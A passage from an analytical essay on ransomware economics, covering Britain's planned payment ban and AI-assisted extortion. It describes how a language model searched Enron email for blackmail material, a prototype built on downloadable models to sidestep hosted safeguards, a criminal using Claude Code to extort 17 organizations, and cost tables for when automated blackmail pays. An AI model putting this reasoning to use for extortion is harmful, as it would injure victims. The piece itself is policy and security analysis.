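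None of these rules is in force yet, but the government plans to enact them through a National Security Bill. More details should come in the National Cyber Action Plan, which officials were aiming to publish on December 9 after several delays (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*).

### Whether attackers would avoid Britain

The government argues that criminals won't attempt attacks that can't earn them money. Many people who deal with ransomware doubt this. In early 2025 RUSI held a workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from infrastructure companies, incident response firms, insurers and law firms, along with regulators and officials. Some argued that most attackers are opportunists who don't specifically target Britain, so a British ban is unlikely to reduce attacks much. They also said that British victims are probably a single-digit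 percentage of the world's total.

For example, if 5 percent of victims are British and the ban covers a fifth of those, it covers 1 percent of all victims. An attacker that hits organizations at random would lose about 1 percent of its income, too little to give it a reason to switch to another crime.

But an attacker who breaks in at random can still decide afterward whether to pursue the victim. A gang that negotiates in person can save itself weeks of work by moving on when it finds that its victim is a British school that can't legally pay. The ban might then spare the school some of the harm even though it didn't prevent the break-in. If software does the negotiating, moving on saves the gang very little.

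For the ban to deter attackers, they also have to know who isn't allowed to pay. Schools and hospitals are easy to recognize, but the government won't publish a definitive list of the infrastructure operators, for security reasons. It will tell only the operators themselves that they are covered. A government spokesperson didn't respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is covered.

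Suppose an energy supplier would pay 20 percent of the time if the law allowed it, and an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the ban covers that supplier. The attacker then expects payment 10 percent of the time, which is still five times the 2 percent needed to break even on the human-run attack in the earlier example. A public list of covered suppliers would show the attacker which ones were unlikely to pay, but also which ones to attack instead. A covered supplier could tell the attacker about the ban during negotiations, but attackers will soon expect every victim to say this.

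The limits of the ban cause a similar problem. If it doesn't cover suppliers, an attacker could disrupt a hospital by attacking a company that is still free to pay. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for several health organizations, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. Respondents to the government's consultation disagreed about whether a ban should extend to suppliers like this one. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, noted in 2025 that the government hadn't settled this or explained how it would detect illegal payments.

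RUSI's 2025 commentary *Ransomware* warns that Britain's ban could at first bring more attacks. It predicts that low-level criminals will look for easier targets abroad. But the groups that supply ransomware to others have more to lose if bans spread, so they might attack Britain to make its ban look like a failure. This follows the same logic as the reputation models, except that the attacks are meant to influence other governments. Such attacks would make sense only for a group large enough to gain from keeping payments legal elsewhere.

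Refusing to pay will also cause heavy losses for some of the covered bodies, and preparing to refuse takes money. Baker McKenzie notes that many public bodies may struggle to afford the preparation, and the £90 million that the government announced alongside the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses.

### What kidnapping can teach about automated extortion

Kidnapping takes a lot of work per victim. If three people guard one hostage for two months, they put in about 180 days of work for a single ransom, and each day adds to the risk of arrest. If limited attention leads extortionists to avoid people who won't pay, the effect should be clearest in kidnapping. Yet the record contains only weak signs of it, since many kidnappers took whoever was nearby. An extortionist whose software costs a few dollars per victim has even less reason to check whether a target will pay.

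Ransomware groups mostly want money, so a reliable refusal to pay should deter them more than it deters terrorists. The Italian mafia is more like them in this respect, and it seems to have turned away from kidnapping partly because other crimes paid better. Ransomware gangs could also move to other crimes, but a gang has less need to give up ransomware to do so if its software can keep running with little attention.

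Even under the firm American policy, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans. That rate could be low enough to discourage people who must guard a hostage for months. But an automated attack that breaks even when 1 victim in 20,000 pays, as in the earlier example, would remain highly profitable under a ban if victims still paid at that rate.

Jenkins considers arrest the strongest deterrent, but it is harder to use against ransomware. Most groups that attack Britain for money are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office, and British police can't simply arrest them. Britain has instead sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024.

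Kidnappers also have more to lose than automated extortionists when they carry out a threat. A kidnapper who kills a hostage has nothing left to sell and usually faces a heavier sentence. An extortionist who publishes one company's files still has thousands of other victims, and the publication may persuade some of them to pay. Automated extortionists could therefore carry out their threats much more often than kidnappers do, and the higher death rates of American and British hostages can't be used to estimate how often.

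Ransomware could eventually provide better evidence than kidnapping has. Jenkins complains that kidnapping databases lack basic details, such as what kidnappers asked for and what they received. British records of ransomware have been thin too. A government survey in 2025 found that about 19,000 businesses had suffered ransomware attacks, while the Cabinet Office says that just over 300 reported one voluntarily in the past year. About half of the businesses in the survey had a rule or policy against paying, but attackers can't easily see such a rule.

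Mandatory reports would show how many medium and large companies face demands, how many refuse to pay, and whether attacks shift toward companies outside the ban. To measure the ban's effect, officials would also need figures from before it began. They could get these by starting the reporting rules a year or two earlier and requiring the public bodies covered by the ban to report too.

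## Demonstrations and incidents of AI-run extortion

The earlier examples assumed that an automated attack costs $10. Researchers' demonstrations and a few reported incidents give some idea of how close extortionists have come to that figure. Software now does much of the searching, the writing and the damage, but people still seem to do most of the negotiating and to handle the money.

### Searching email for something to threaten

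A blackmailer needs to know something damaging, and finding it used to mean hours of reading. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the reading. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* they begin with an equation for what an attack is worth:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack

The last term is a fixed cost, like the enforcers in the protection-racket example. Because it is high, attackers have needed many victims and couldn't afford to tailor the threat to each one, so they made the same threat to everyone, usually to withhold the victim's own files. Carlini and colleagues doubt that those files are what most people would pay the most for.

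The test used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers gave each employee's mail to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, and asked it to describe everyone the employee was emailing. It correctly reported that one man was having an affair with a colleague. The evidence was spread over many messages, in which he discussed groceries with one woman, apparently his wife, and arranged secret meetings with another.

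A simpler search, for passwords and card numbers, cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection. Conventional software did the same search for $1.50 but found only half as many passwords. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably found the affair, and running it over all the email would cost several thousand dollars.

If the Enron search cost $3,000 in total, it cost $20 per employee. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 on a tool that reaches 10,000 people. If one in 150 has a secret like the one found in the Enron test, and half of those pay $3,000 to keep it, the attacker collects an average of $10 per person reached.

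| Who reads the email | Cost per person | Value of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person, two hours at $100 an hour | $200 | −$1,920,000 |
| A model at the 2025 price | $20 | −$120,000 |
| A model 100 times cheaper | $0.20 | $78,000 |

The attacker profits once reading costs less than $8 a person. Prices have fallen that fast before. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini recognized passwords better than the original GPT-4 had at launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now long out of date, so the same search probably costs less than $20 today.

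The results of a search also depend on the material searched. A model processed 680 recordings of Enron's phone calls and meetings for at most $15 and found three that clearly incriminated the company. A search of a million random images from the web, at about a cent each, found 12 with real financial information, or about one per $800.

Carlini and colleagues argue that mistakes barely matter to an attacker, because if 10 percent of attempts rest on something the model made up, the attacker loses only about 10 percent of the value. This is right for one attacker, but if many people received baseless accusations, they would learn to ignore them, as most did with sextortion spam. Accurate threats would then also become less credible unless they quoted the evidence.

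The experiment covers only part of the work of extortion, because nobody contacted a victim. It is still relevant to the execution cost c, because a blackmailer has to know whom to tell, and the model's description of the affair also identified the wife.

### A run that costs seventy cents

Md Raz and colleagues at New York University automated a later stage. Once someone starts their prototype, *Ransomware 3.0*, a model works out which files matter, chooses whether to steal, lock or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. The researchers tested it in environments representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They expect tailored notes to be more believable and put more pressure on the victim.

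The demonstration did not include breaking into the computer, negotiating, or collecting the ransom. The $0.70 of model use per run therefore pays only for doing the harm and writing the first ransom note, and the harm was already cheap to do in ransomware attacks. Access to a victim's network sold for an average of $439 in early 2026, more than 600 times as much, and someone still has to negotiate with the victim.

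Raz and colleagues used models that anyone can download and run, partly because companies that host commercial models block such requests and suspend the accounts that make them. Those safeguards mainly hinder attackers who want the strongest models.

The prototype also caused a false alarm. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock was the university's prototype, which the researchers had uploaded to a public malware-checking service.

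Newer models are far more capable than the ones in either demonstration. Tasks that the older models failed at in 2025 may be easy now, so the results are better read as a lower limit on what attackers can automate.

### One criminal and seventeen organizations

In the same month as the false alarm, Anthropic reported a real case. One criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

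The agent did much of the work of reaching the victims and helped decide which data to take. It then read the stolen financial records to judge how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal set the goal, gave the agent standing instructions, and presumably answered the victims and handled any money. Anthropic closed the accounts but didn't say how many of the 17 victims paid.

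According to Anthropic, the criminal hit all 17 victims within about a month. At the 40 hours per victim assumed for a human-run attack, one person would have needed four months. One person working for a single month would have spent about 10 hours on each victim, which makes the attack cost k about $1,000. That is a quarter of the human-run figure but a hundred times the $10 assumed for an automated attack. The estimate is rough, since the criminal may have had help and may not have finished with every victim.

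Anthropic could describe the case because the criminal used its model. If he had run a downloaded model on his own computers, no AI company would have seen it.

Cases like this also make it harder for victims to judge whom they are dealing with. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), three Anthropic researchers review a year of the company's investigations. Their findings challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good guide to the danger. Victims have used similar clues to guess whether they face an established gang, which has to protect its reputation for keeping promises. One person with an AI agent may look like such a gang but have no reputation to protect.

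### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, described an AI agent extorting a database owner. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, a model linked all the steps into a complete extortion operation on its own, so entering ransomware now costs only as much as running an agent. None of the steps was new. At that point, neither the victim, the police, nor any other security firm had confirmed the account, and Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks.

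In RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (August 2026), cybercrime specialists Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl dispute the "on its own" claim, writing that a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attacks at every stage.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since an agent can carry out every step while someone watches. The attention bottleneck depends on how much time that person spends per victim. The infrastructure only has to be built once, but choosing a victim and supervising the attack take time in every case. Cutting that time from 40 hours per attack to one would let the same person handle 40 times as many victims.

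The security company WatchGuard lists JADEPUFFER as both ransomware and a wiper, meaning software that destroys data. If the data is gone, the promise credibility s is zero and no ransom is worth paying. If cheap agents destroy data carelessly, victims could learn that payment doesn't work, which would hurt genuine extortionists as Fang and colleagues' fake ransomware does.

### Chatbots that negotiate

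Negotiation has depended on human time more than any other part of extortion. In July 2025 the security company EclecticIQ reported that a new ransomware group, Global Group, was offering its affiliates AI chatbots to negotiate with victims. The chatbots would help affiliates who speak little English. The offer shows that the group thought affiliates would want the chatbots, but not how well the chatbots bargain.

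The response firm S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), AI has improved attackers' communication, while negotiators have become more erratic. S-RM doesn't regard fully autonomous attacks as the main risk.

A chatbot could plausibly do much of the negotiating, since LockBit's negotiators mostly followed a script. But the savings for a gang would be limited, and a chatbot's greater patience would often not help, because the victim never replied in many of the LockBit chats and few victims of CL0P's Oracle campaign did.

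A chatbot could even weaken the attacker's position, because it would let the victim make counteroffers, which a take-it-or-leave-it program rules out.

The table shows which parts of the work software did in each case.

| Case | Reaching the victim | Running the demand | Carrying out the threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron email test | Not tested | Found the secret | Not tested, though it identified whom to tell |
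| *Ransomware 3.0* | Not tested | Wrote the note | Did the damage |
| The 17 organizations | Much of it, under one person's direction | Set the price and wrote the notes | Unclear |
| JADEPUFFER | Most of it, after a person chose the target | Made the demand | Did the damage |
| Global Group | Not by the chatbot | Offered to negotiate | Not by the chatbot |

### What "linked to AI" means

The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) seems out of proportion to these few cases. The 84% figure comes from a survey in Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026). Semperis sells software that protects and restores the systems that control who can log in to a company's network. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organizations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’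 homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Semperis describes the 84 percent as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40 percent of respondents had an AI-based attack, and that 44 percent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84, so the 84 percent may be their sum. If so, more than half of it consists of attacks on the victim's AI, which a person could have carried out by hand.

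The survey also counted organizations, while the headline is about attacks. About 69 percent of the organizations had suffered more than one successful attack in the past year, and the survey presumably counted an organization if even one of its attacks involved AI. Victims have trouble telling what tools an attacker used, because either a model or a competent criminal could produce a well-written message.

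Other surveys produced lower figures because they asked different questions. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) and *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* (Greenberg, 2026) both report Proofpoint's figure. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives the lowest.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
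| --- | --- | --- |
| Semperis | AI played some part in a ransomware attack | 84% |
| Proofpoint | AI made the ransomware attack more effective | 65% |
| Semperis | An AI-based ransomware attack | 40% |
| IBM | An AI-generated attack of any kind | Just over 25% |

None of these questions was about who set the ransom, negotiated or carried out the threat. Proofpoint's respondents mostly credited AI with making the first approach more convincing. Its strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, told Greenberg that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it. Of the three costs, the surveys mainly cover the cost of reaching the victim.

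In the Semperis survey, 19 percent of victims, or about 230 organizations, also reported a physical intrusion by the attackers. That is hard to reconcile with gangs that mostly work from abroad, and it is a reason to treat all the survey's figures with caution. Pogorelec also reports threats against employees' family or friends at 37 percent of the organizations, and false emergency calls that sent police to someone's location at 23 percent. If these figures are even partly right, some extortionists are putting more human effort into each victim, since software can send threatening texts but can't yet break into an office.

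The share of Semperis's respondents who paid fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025 and 59 percent in 2026. Any help AI gave attackers over those years did not make victims in this survey more willing to pay.

### The case that little has changed

Lyne and MacColl think that predictions of an AI revolution in extortion misunderstand what drives criminals. Poorly protected victims are so plentiful that gangs can keep using methods that already work. Developing a new method takes time and may fail, so criminals do it when it raises their profits or when something has reduced them, and they have little reason to do it just because a new technology has arrived.

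They support this with the history of ransomware, which became a large business in the late 2010s using software much like the banking malware of the previous decade. The important changes were commercial:

- Gangs moved from individuals to organizations, which could afford larger ransoms.
- People ran each attack and tailored the stolen data and the opening demand to the victim.
- Criminals specialized, which made each part of the work cheaper.
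- Some groups organized themselves like businesses.
- Cryptocurrency gave them a reliable way to collect payment.
- Brand names made gangs notorious and helped victims trust them to keep a bargain.

On this view, AI tools that find large numbers of software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, won't produce many more victims, because access to victims doesn't limit the extortion business. Criminals will experiment with agents like JADEPUFFER, but they are unlikely to adopt them widely unless existing methods become much less profitable.

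Other evidence up to the end of 2025 is consistent with this. The security company Securin analyzed thousands of confirmed victims of 117 groups and found that AI had made extortion faster and easier to get into but hadn't fully automated it, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. Malwarebytes, another security company, concluded that intrusions run by people at keyboards still dominated in 2025, Channel Dive reported.

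The argument is strongest for established gangs, which already have a method that works. It applies less well to the criminal in Anthropic's report, because a newcomer with an agent has no old method to give up. The argument also depends on existing methods staying profitable, which has become less certain since income per claimed attack fell sharply in 2025. If gangs innovate when returns fall, they now have a reason to, and cheaper attacks are one way to keep income up while fewer victims pay.

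The second item on the list is also evidence against the conclusion. Ransomware became more profitable when people began to study each victim and tailor the demand. The models did this kind of work in the Enron test and in the attacks on the 17 organizations. If tailoring became cheap enough to use on small victims, it would change the business in much the way Lyne and MacColl consider important.

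George Balston is more concerned in a second RUSI commentary, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026). He writes that criminals are rapidly adopting AI, and cites a Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass campaign with an attack tool probably developed with AI. Such a tool would reduce the difficulty of reaching victims, which Lyne and MacColl think is the least important obstacle.

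### Whether CL0P's overload supports the attention argument

Lyne and MacColl argue that access isn't the limit, citing signs that CL0P had trouble managing all the victims of its MOVEit campaign. They take this as a reason to expect little from AI. It is also some of the most direct evidence that attention was the bottleneck, because a gang with more victims than it can handle is short of working time.

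If gangs already have more victims than they can manage, software that only finds more of them adds little. Software that could sort the stolen data, answer victims and set prices would matter much more, and AI agents have started to do some of this.

But limited working time may not have been the main reason CL0P lost income. Its payment rate stayed low even in much smaller later campaigns, apparently because victims doubted that payment would protect them, and faster replies wouldn't have changed that. So removing the limit on an extortionist's attention would probably help more when victims want locked files back than when they are paying for silence.

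Forecasters have for a while expected AI to change ransomware soon. Malwarebytes predicted that in 2026 fully autonomous ransomware would let individuals and small crews attack many targets at once. Near the end of that year, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reported that Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expected techniques to change significantly over the next year, with AI making attacks more profitable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered ransomware to hit the country's infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft already sees AI automating ransomware attacks, according to *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026).

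Payment records can help check these forecasts. If human time stopped being scarce, extortionists would find it worthwhile to threaten many more small victims, as DeadBolt's operators did, and the typical ransom would fall. But the median payment Chainalysis recorded rose in 2025, which suggests that human time mostly remained scarce through that year, although very small payments are easy to miss. Chainalysis's 2026 figures will be the first to cover the months after JADEPUFFER.
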